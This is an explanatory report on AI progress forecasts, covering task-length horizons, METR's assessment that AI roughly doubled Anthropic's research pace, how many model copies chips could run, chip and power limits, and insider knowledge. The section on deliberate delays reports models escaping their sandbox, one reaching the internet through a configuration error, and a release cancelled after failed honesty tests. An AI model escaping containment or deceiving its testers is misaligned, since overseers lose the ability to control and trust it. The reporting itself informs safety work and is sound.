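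OpenAI's percentages suggest that he is right about the 80% horizon but not the 50% horizon. If we treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, only slightly slower than on the benchmarks. The 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, because each curve is fitted to only two groups of tasks and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in either group. But the pattern resembles the one for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in which agents have become much more likely to finish long tasks but still aren't reliable enough to do short ones unsupervised.

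OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if staff have learned to choose tasks that agents are good at.

Epoch avoided some of this by testing six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

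### What would settle it

The most useful test would keep the real tasks fixed. A company could save several hundred jobs its researchers did this autumn, give them to each new model, and have people mark the results without knowing who or what produced them. If the 80% horizon on that sample doubled every four or five months, the benchmark trend would carry over with a delay forecasters could calculate. If only the 50% horizon grew, companies would get more and more work out of AI but would still need people to check nearly all of it.

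OpenAI's existing figures support a cruder prediction. If its 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, agents should complete half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks by about May 2027. If they still complete only about 35% by then, that would be strong evidence against the forecasts for 2027, unless staff had started delegating much harder work.

Determining the length of the benchmark horizon will be expensive. At $150 an hour, one person's attempt at a month-long task costs about $25,000, and METR needs several people for each task and many tasks of each length. Models' judgement may be cheaper to track. METR can ask every new model to produce an evaluation, and its researchers will know fairly soon whether they want to use it.

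## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An AI company can gain a lot from a model that still fails at most month-long tasks. If the model helps researchers test more ideas each week, the next model arrives sooner and benchmark scores rise faster. METR spent 11 weeks looking for this effect at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company had roughly doubled its pace and that AI was probably the main cause. The published version leaves out much of the evidence for both conclusions, so readers need to examine METR's reasoning closely.

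### What METR had access to

METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the pace from rising further. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

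Anthropic gave METR the benchmark scores of models it hadn't released, and figures on computing power, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. METR could also see how much more efficient the company's algorithms had become, which staff were behind which advances, and what research AI had done by itself. thezvi reprints the list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews, of which there were about 15, covered a wide range of topics but excluded the most sensitive ones. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who METR believes know more than anyone else there about measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research.

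Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask for or get access to the unreleased models. METR knows about them from interviews and from scores and other records that Anthropic supplied.

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cut evidence included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, thezvi notes. The cuts also kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to an Associated Press story on NewsBreak. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the evidence it could and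 couldn't discuss.

Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the argument. METR warns that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the project came to believe that the pace had doubled.

### How much faster the models are improving

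In the public part of the analysis, METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR dated each unreleased model from when most of Anthropic's staff could first use it.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same analysis with other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
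| With models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times; neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score and treats the choice of models as fixed, as Brinsa explains. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, because test results show which tasks a model solved but not how much harder one task was than another. If the tasks that only the newest models can do are far harder than the rest, recent progress has been faster than if they are only slightly harder. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone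 are therefore compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the company has improved less since then than the main analysis implies. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 would be the misleading figure.

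Evidence from outside Anthropic somewhat supports the first explanation. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, scores have risen only 17% faster since August 2025 than the best public scores have since late 2024, which is far short of a doubling. The comparison is rough, because the two indexes may differ in scale and Epoch's figure tracks the best model from any company. Anthropic may have been partly catching up after a slow period, which METR lists as one reason its own estimate of the acceleration could be too high.

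METR also warns that the AECI consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so the doubling may not extend to messier work. But it says the figure could also be too low, because some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently risen again and the index has at times grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

The doubling surprised METR's staff. They had reasoned that research gets harder as it advances and that much of AI's progress depends on adding computing power, so a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in something else. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, who had not expected anyone to be surprised. METR's earlier scepticism makes it less likely that the team simply found what it was looking for. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that changed their minds.

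### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored above the trend on coding tests. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists some less dramatic explanations than an acceleration. One good model could be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might have caught up. It might also have made one unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring forward gains it would otherwise have made later. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large.

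METR's later data make a fluke less likely, because the newer internal models look more like a lasting change in trend than a single jump. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but it can't rule out that Anthropic was catching up.

Hiring is another possible cause, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest. But hiring alone is unlikely to explain a doubling. If a team's output rises with the square root of its size, the rule that fitted Greenblatt's model earlier, Anthropic would need four times as many researchers as it would have had at its old rate of hiring. Hiring could still have contributed a good deal in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part.

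METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. The estimate is subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. The interviews suggest how AI could have had such an effect. One researcher said that an idea could once take a day or two to code, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, staff now test far more ideas. AI mostly assists people instead of working alone, though staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the cuts, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to his summary of one of them, in the statement that ETV Bharat printed, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

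Lifland and colleagues combine METR's two guesses, a doubled pace and an 80% share for AI, to estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this number is to assume that the causes multiply, so that each cause's share becomes an exponent:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 for AI, and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 for everything else.

Multiplying the two gives the original doubling. If the causes added up instead, AI's figure would be 1.8, so the choice of method matters little. METR's uncertainty about the overall pace matters much more. The multiplicative formula gives about 1.2 for AI if the pace is 1.3 instead of 2, and about 2.4 if the pace is 3.

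The formula also helps with Karthik Tadepalli's objection that Anthropic probably gave its researchers far more computing power for experiments. He estimated that this could have made progress 1.24 times as fast, which is more than METR's split leaves for all the causes other than AI together. If he is right and the pace has really doubled, AI is left with at most

2 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 1.6,

which is still around 70% of the acceleration. But if the pace has risen only 1.4 times, as it does when METR includes other developers' models, AI is left with 1.13. So the argument about whether AI's share is 70% or 80% is much less important than whether Anthropic's pace has really doubled.

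### Why twelve times faster workers don't mean twelve times faster progress

The 12-fold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported is six times METR's figure for the company's pace. As in the ten-month project, both figures could be right. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work 12 times as fast and does nothing for the remaining 20%. A project that used to take 100 days now takes

80 ÷ 12 + 20 ≈ 26.7 days,

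so the whole goes 3.75 times as fast. Three quarters of the remaining time goes on the work that AI doesn't help with. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only five times as fast.

Better research is also only one source of progress. If half of it comes from better algorithms, as Scott Alexander estimated, and algorithms improve 3.75 times as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, overall progress is

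(3.75 + 1) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.4

times as fast. This still leaves out the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find, which would lower it further.

We can also work backwards from the estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If half of progress comes from algorithms, they have to improve 2 × 1.7 − 1 = 2.4 times as fast. AI can achieve that by making 80% of the work about 3.7 times as fast, so we can accept the estimate without believing the staff's figure of 12. The 80% is an invented number, though, and a smaller share would require a larger gain.

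Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code written, instead of people's opinions, to estimate how much AI had raised researchers' productivity. He started from the eightfold rise in daily code that Anthropic had reported and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled productivity under every economic model he considered.

For example, a researcher might have spent half the day coding and half on other work. If every experiment needs fixed amounts of both, faster coding can at most double the number of experiments, and with it the amount of useful code, because the other work then fills the day. An eightfold rise in useful code therefore means that researchers are using more code with each hour of other work, for instance by testing many versions of an idea instead of choosing one. Under a common assumption, output depends equally on the two kinds of work and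 rises with the square root of each, so the researcher's output grows to √8, or about 2.8, times its earlier level.

This assumes a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. If the average line is worth half as much, the gain falls to √4, or 2. A comment on Kwa's note describes how that could happen if people test many more product ideas but find good ones only about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

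### The companies' own measures

Before METR's report, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version that METR read. There it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private data to calculate 1.97 for one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

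The difference affects whether Anthropic had reached the thresholds in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't describing her own project, thought the full assessment indicated that Anthropic had passed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". According to thezvi, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September technical document for Claude Opus 5.5.

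In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could replace researchers. The November report describes a very similar situation, in which people are still in charge and most of the gain comes from AI assisting them.

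Anthropic also measures automation directly. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If AI sped up only the work it leads, and did that work instantly, research would go just

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come mostly from AI's help with the other 74%, which agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR.

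A rising share needn't mean faster research, either. Suppose researchers carry on with 100 projects as before, and Claude leads 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. Claude now leads 26% of the projects, but the researchers finish their own work no sooner. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, objects to any measure of the "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AI changes what work a company does. The 26% is better evidence of how independently Claude can work than of how much faster Anthropic is moving.

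OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the company's own data, more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in, which suggests that the intern needs a lot of supervision. OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of its overall research pace comparable to METR's figure for Anthropic. Its claim is about what the system can do, and a company could build such a system without its research speeding up much.

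Ramez Naam concludes from the same data that reliable performance on real research tasks has hardly improved. If so, OpenAI is further from research without people than its benchmark scores suggest. But an unreliable agent can still save a lot of time if somebody can check its work quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and briefing an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. With the success rate that OpenAI reported in March for tasks of two to four hours, 23%, the average time is

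20 minutes + 77% of 3 hours ≈ 2.6 hours.

At October's 46% success rate, the average time per task is just under two hours. The researcher now does these tasks 1.54 times as fast as without the agent, up from 1.13 times, even though the agent still fails more often than it succeeds. If checking took an hour and a half instead of 20 minutes, using the agent would slow the researcher down. Naam's finding is therefore evidence against research being automated in 2027, but it is compatible with AI already helping researchers work faster.

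### Whether the pace will keep rising

METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. It infers a significant risk that better models will speed up progress even more, because it saw neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns.

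Anthropic could avoid all these bottlenecks and still settle at a steady pace twice as fast as before. For the pace to keep rising, AI's help has to grow faster than research gets harder. In the 100-day project, doubling AI's speed on its 80% of the work, from 12 times as fast to 24, raises the overall speed-up only from 3.75 times to 4.3. Keeping AI at 12 times as fast but extending its help to 90% of the work raises the overall speed-up to 5.7 times.

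Further acceleration would therefore come mainly from AI taking over work that it can't yet speed up. Some of that is waiting for experiments, and AI could shorten the wait by designing smaller ones. Some of it is judgement, such as deciding what to test and what the results mean, and METR's own tests in November suggested that models were still poor at this. METR expects "fully autonomous contributions" to play a larger role soon. If these extend only to routine parts of training, the pace may level off, but a model that could run whole lines of research would remove much of the remaining 20%.

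### What Anthropic and others could do to find out

When METR's report appeared, McCandlish said Anthropic would in the coming weeks publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its safety policy. That analysis would be most useful if it gave growth rates for research staff and for the computing power used in experiments. Outsiders could then repeat the estimate of how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from other causes, without learning which algorithms had worked. Anthropic may still consider those numbers too sensitive to publish, since it withheld much of what METR learned about the causes of the speed-up.

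Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the current productivity gain from AI is unusually practical to investigate. The author would expect very capable AI much sooner if the gain turned out to be higher than he thinks, and he guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the gain were lower. He suggests asking employees who have thought carefully about the question instead of a random sample. Researchers would then have to correct for low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy. The answers would still be opinions, but better ones than quick votes in a chat channel.

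Anthropic could also run an experiment in which it gives each new internal model to a random half of its research teams a month before the others, then compares how far the teams get. The company would have to keep each team's share of the chips fixed, because teams with the better model would otherwise want to run more experiments, which would leave fewer chips for the others. The result would show how much AI speeds up a team, but not how much the extra research improves the next model.

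A review like METR's, done at OpenAI or Google, would test whether AI is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Those companies also use very capable models in their research, so if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it should have sped them up noticeably too. If the review found the same acceleration, it would be much harder to explain Anthropic's figures by a slow start or a burst of hiring.

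Anthropic's next few models will also help show whether AI is causing the faster progress. A company can't keep gaining from catching up once it leads, and a burst of hiring adds less as the team grows, but AI's contribution should increase with each better model. If the AECI keeps rising at least twice as fast as it used to through the middle of 2027, AI will be the most likely reason. If its growth slows towards the old rate while staff are using better models than they have now, METR's estimate of 80% was probably too high.

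## Could powerful AI be run at scale once it is built?

How much a better model speeds up research also depends on how many copies of it a company can run. The number is usually large, because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy. Companies train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics chips, while a running copy needs only a few dozen, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. When training ends, the company can run copies on the same chips.

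### From a training run to a workforce

Language models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of a word. To produce a token, a model uses each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token. In training it also has to work out how to change each parameter. This takes two further calculations, each about as expensive as producing the token, as *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) explains, so training costs about 6N operations per token. If a company trains on D tokens and then spends the same number of operations on running the model, it gets

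6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

The size of the model cancels out. A larger model costs more to run, but the company also needed more chips to train it.

Suppose training takes 100 days and uses 20 trillion tokens. Over the next 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the same chips can produce 60 trillion tokens:

60 trillion ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 7 million tokens a second.

People think at very roughly 10 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or a little over eight a second. At 10 tokens a second, the chips can do as much thinking as 700,000 people working at the same time. Since the copies never stop, matching them would take almost three million people working 40-hour weeks.

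That figure is too high for current systems, partly because chips do less useful work when they run a model than when they train it. In training, the text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens at once. A running model has to finish one token before it starts the next, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes that training uses 40% of a chip's theoretical capacity, while Epoch AI estimates 5% to 30% for running models. At 10%, the estimate of 700,000 workers falls to 175,000. Running a model with less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster, recovers some of the lost capacity.

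Reinforcement learning can raise the number of copies a company can run, because it adds to the computing power needed for training without making the model larger. If it takes as much computing power as pre-training and the company does both within the same 100 days, the company needs twice as many chips and can later run twice as many copies. If the company does one after the other on the same chips, the number of copies stays the same.

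Long reasoning makes a bigger difference. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. That is about 3 to 28 times as many as the simple calculation assumes, which is 10 tokens a second, or 36,000 an hour.

Models also solve harder problems when they make many attempts and keep the best one. When answers are easy to check, developers can make up for as much as a thousandfold cut in training compute this way, but each task then takes up to a million times more computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if a new system needs 100 times as much computing power per task, its developer can use it on only 1% as many tasks at once.

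With chips running at 10% of capacity, 300,000 tokens for an hour's work, and two attempts at each task, the number of workers is

(7 million ÷ 4) × 3,600 ÷ (300,000 × 2) ≈ 10,000.

These inputs are only plausible guesses, but they cut the workforce by a factor of almost 70. Even so, the remaining 10,000 would roughly equal Epoch AI's estimate of the combined staff of all the leading AI companies, and would work day and night.

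### Why published estimates differ

Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI could have replaced in September 2025 if GPT-5 had been able to do their jobs. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, and GPT-5 produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that output by 240,000 tokens a day per person gives 80 million workers. Dividing it by the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of METR's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch combined the two methods to get an estimate of 7 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second, gave Epoch only about 100,000.

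*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, calculates how many copies of an AI a leading company could run on 6% of its chips. *Compute as People* (Milkweed) considers all the available chips and still reaches a low number of copies.

| Estimate | Chips counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from tokens | OpenAI's chips for running models, September 2025 | 7 million workers (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million) |
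| Epoch AI, from the brain | The same | About 100,000 workers |
| Dean | 6% of the leading company's chips, early 2027 | 300,000 copies at about 20 times human speed |
| Amodei, cited by Forethought | Those that trained the model | Millions of copies |
| Milkweed | All available chips | About 1% of the world's knowledge workers |

Dean's 300,000 copies would do as much thinking as six million people, so his figure is close to Epoch's. The discussion under *Counting AGIs* includes a much higher estimate by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky. He wrote in 2022 that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year. Running 300 million copies for a year, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would take about 10³¹ operations, some 500 times the largest training run that Dean expected by early 2027. If companies reach human-level AI with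 much less training than that, they will also have far fewer chips to run it on.

A commenter in the same discussion objects to counting only the chips that trained the model, because a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn more from each chip than anyone else and could outbid other customers until most of the world's computing power was running its AI. Another commenter replies that existing contracts tie up many of those chips and that the revenue arrives only once customers decide to buy. The disagreement is mostly about timing, since the training chips determine how many copies can run in the first months and the world's supply of chips determines it later.

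### Chips and electricity

In November 2026, the largest AI data centre was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, according to the Epoch ranking in Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana was second, with the equivalent of 818,000. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028. If 480,000 H100s can run seven million GPT-5 workers, that site could run about 75 million. If powerful AI needs 100 times as much computing power per task as GPT-5, it could still run about 750,000 workers.

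Nobody can buy chips as fast as they would like, though. Dean expected advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and production of the fast memory itself to limit growth in chip output to about 1.65 times a year through 2027. With better chip designs, total computing power would grow about 2.25 times a year. He expected the supply of silicon wafers to limit growth in output to around 1.25 times a year after 2027, which agrees with Scott Alexander's expectation of a computing shortage around 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, processors and memory were scarce in late 2026 and demand far exceeded supply.

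Electricity is the other main constraint. Many American developers install their own gas turbines because they can't get a large enough grid connection, but turbine shortages have pushed some delivery estimates to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. SpaceX has 89 turbines at Colossus 2, with a combined capacity of about 2.5 gigawatts. It will eventually be allowed to run only about half of that capacity, and has promised to phase out the temporary turbines by July 2027. Local opposition also causes delays. Lawsuits have held up a project in Utah that might eventually use nine gigawatts, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area.

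The shortage of power may be due more to permits and equipment than to a lasting shortage of energy. Elon Musk is "highly confident" that SpaceX can add 10 gigawatts in 2027 to the three it has now, and Tom's Hardware reports that outside analysts think this is possible if everything goes well. In Inner Mongolia, the Chinese company Envision built the first 120 megawatts of a campus in less than a year, at about a fifth of the American cost, with its own wind farms and batteries.

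Running copies is also easier to fit around these constraints than training is. Companies prefer to train a model in one place. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* also describes a "latency wall", a minimum time for each training step that more chips can't shorten. Separate copies don't have to wait for one another, so a company can spread them over many smaller sites.

Whether power limits AI before 2030 depends on how many AI workers are run. On Epoch's figures, each GPT-5 worker uses about 7% of an H100. Dean estimates that an H100's worth of computing takes about 700 watts in 2026, so a worker uses about 50 watts. If each task took 100 times as much computing, a worker would use five kilowatts. A million such workers would need five gigawatts, half of what Dean expects one leading company to use at the end of 2027. A hundred million would need 500 gigawatts, about eight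 times what he expects all the world's AI data centres to use at that date. Shortages of chips and power are therefore likely to prevent AI from replacing most office workers before 2030, but not from outnumbering the world's AI researchers.

Money hasn't been the tightest limit so far. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, by the Financial Times's count. The companies assume customers will keep buying more AI. If sales fell short, they could cancel data centres long before they ran out of chips or turbines.

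Inside an AI company, experiments compete with copies of the AI for chips. Dean expected the leading company in late 2027 to use 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Running more researchers would have left each with too little computing power for experiments.

### The cost of a completed task

A software engineer might charge $50 to $100 for an hour's debugging that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10, as Epoch AI calculated from 2025 prices. That is the cost of an attempt, and somebody may have to check the result. Suppose an attempt costs $5, checking takes 20 minutes of a $75-an-hour engineer's time, and half the attempts succeed. A completed task then costs

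($5 + $25) ÷ 0.5 = $60,

which saves only a fifth of the engineer's $75. Halving the price of tokens would bring the cost down to $55, while raising the success rate to 80% would bring it down to $37.50. For work like this, companies gain more from reliable models than from cheap ones.

The first systems to match human experts may be much more expensive to run, because developers could reach that level by having them think for longer or make more attempts. Forethought says there may be a period when such a system exists but costs more than the people it could replace. The system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which allows it to cost more than human labour, without putting many people out of work.

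If powerful AI is too expensive to run at scale when it is first built, that might not last long. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been falling about fourfold a year. If running costs fell as fast, a system that cost ten times as much as a person would fall to the person's cost in about 20 months. Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for example by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI uses a simple formula in which output is proportional to the computing power for running models multiplied by the computing power for training them, so doubling both quadruples output. The formula stops working once a model is so well trained that further training hardly helps.

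### Capacity and use

A company with enough chips to run a million AI workers can still find few customers ready to use them. In August 2026, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. American firms of all sizes are further behind. The share telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

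On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a median of ten years for the delay between AI being capable of a job and being used for it, with a 25% chance that the delay will be under three years. A firm that adopted computers had to hire technicians and security experts and buy specialised software, but a sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself, starting the day after the firm signed a contract. He thinks almost all of the chance of a delay longer than ten years comes from regulation. He also thinks regulatory delay has limits, because regulators held up the self-driving car company Waymo for only about five years, and AI companies could show regulators evidence of success in unregulated jobs.

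Slow adoption needn't hold up research inside AI companies, but it would leave them with less money for the next data centres.

### Deliberate delay

In 2026, AI companies also began to slow down deliberately. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

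OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it moved training into offline environments and used its strongest models to look for ways out of them, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the models found previously unknown software flaws, including one in a widely used compression tool.

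OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cancelling a release doesn't necessarily slow research, since the company may still use the model internally. Epoch has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

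These delays were too short to matter much to a forecast measured in years. An 11-day pause delays a date by 11 days at most, and METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled by October despite its pause. The delays do show that companies will stop valuable work after a serious incident, and a worse incident could lead to a longer stop. The slowdown that Amodei called for in September would have to last much longer and include his competitors to affect the forecast much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself, but President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

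Most forecasters leave out such a slowdown because it depends on politics, where they have no trend to extrapolate. Including one would also make a forecast less useful to the people deciding whether to slow down, who need to know what will happen if they don't. Anyone who wants to predict what will actually happen has to adjust these forecasts for the chance of a slowdown.

Suppose one forecaster gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nothing slows development, and another gives a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date. If the two are independent, the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2028 falls to 50% × 70% = 35%. But a slowdown is more likely if AI is advancing quickly. If the chance of a slowdown is 50% in the futures where powerful AI would otherwise arrive by then, and 10% in the rest, the average is still 30%, but the chance of powerful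 AI by the end of 2028 falls to 50% × 50% = 25%.

### What would settle it

Developers could remove most of the guesswork about how many tasks their chips could handle by publishing how much computing power each new model uses per completed task, including failed attempts. Anyone could then estimate the number by dividing the total computing power of a company's chips by that figure. The price of using a model isn't enough to work this out alone, because a company can sell at a loss or charge far more than its costs.

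Construction is easier to follow because Epoch tracks it through satellite images and permits. If the New Mexico site has its 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, shortages of chips and power won't have slowed the largest projects much. If it and similar sites are a year or more late, the estimates of AI workforces for 2029 and 2030 are too high.

The cost of the first automated researchers will be the hardest number to find out. If an AI company has a system that can replace its best researchers but still gives most of the work to people because the system is too expensive, there will be a gap between building powerful AI and running it at scale. If the company is running tens of thousands of copies within weeks, there will be almost no gap for AI research, even if other industries take years longer to use it at scale.

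## How much insiders know that the public does not

An AI company's staff would know about its first automated researchers before anyone else did. Their forecasts deserve extra weight to the extent that such private knowledge makes them more accurate. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, guessed that an employee's private information is about as useful as seeing two and a half months into the future.

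### The crystal ball

Shlegeris thinks that having all the private information he would normally get from a job at a leading AI company would be about as useful to him as seeing everything he will know 2.5 months from now. Company staff he has asked typically give a similar estimate, though he would like someone to do a proper survey.

Shlegeris's number applies to a well-connected researcher. He talks to people at the companies all the time, and some of them tell him things that sound like leaks of important secrets. People who rely on published papers and the news would learn more from working at one of the companies, so the figure should be higher for them.

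He also asks which gift would do more to help him make AI go well, not which would most improve his forecasts. The private knowledge he values most is about safety practice, such as how companies train a model's character, what goes wrong when they do, and how managers react to signs that a model has the wrong goals. Little of that helps predict when powerful AI will arrive. Forecasters would learn more from early knowledge of new algorithms and what new models can do, and Shlegeris thinks outsiders miss less in both areas. That suggests a figure below 2.5 months for forecasting. However, he doesn't discuss private evidence on how much AI speeds up a company's own research, which many of the forecasts with the earliest arrival dates now depend on.

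Seeing news even a few months early can change a forecast a great deal. Between August and November 2026, Lifland moved his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. If he had seen November's news in August, he could have made that change then. He would have learned much less from early news of the months before August, since the AI Futures Project's update for that period changed its methods more than its dates. An insider who is 2.5 months ahead will therefore usually agree with well-informed outsiders but occasionally differ from them by years.

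Readers who commented on the essay disagreed about whether the estimate was too low or too high. One thought employees learn most by running their own experiments and questioning colleagues about theirs, so reading a company's files would teach an outsider much less than working there. Another pointed out that a job can also make people less perceptive. Employees who believe their company has found the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it, much as established firms have dismissed start-ups they knew about. A third reader thought companies had already published a fair amount about character training, which would reduce the value of Shlegeris's most valuable category.

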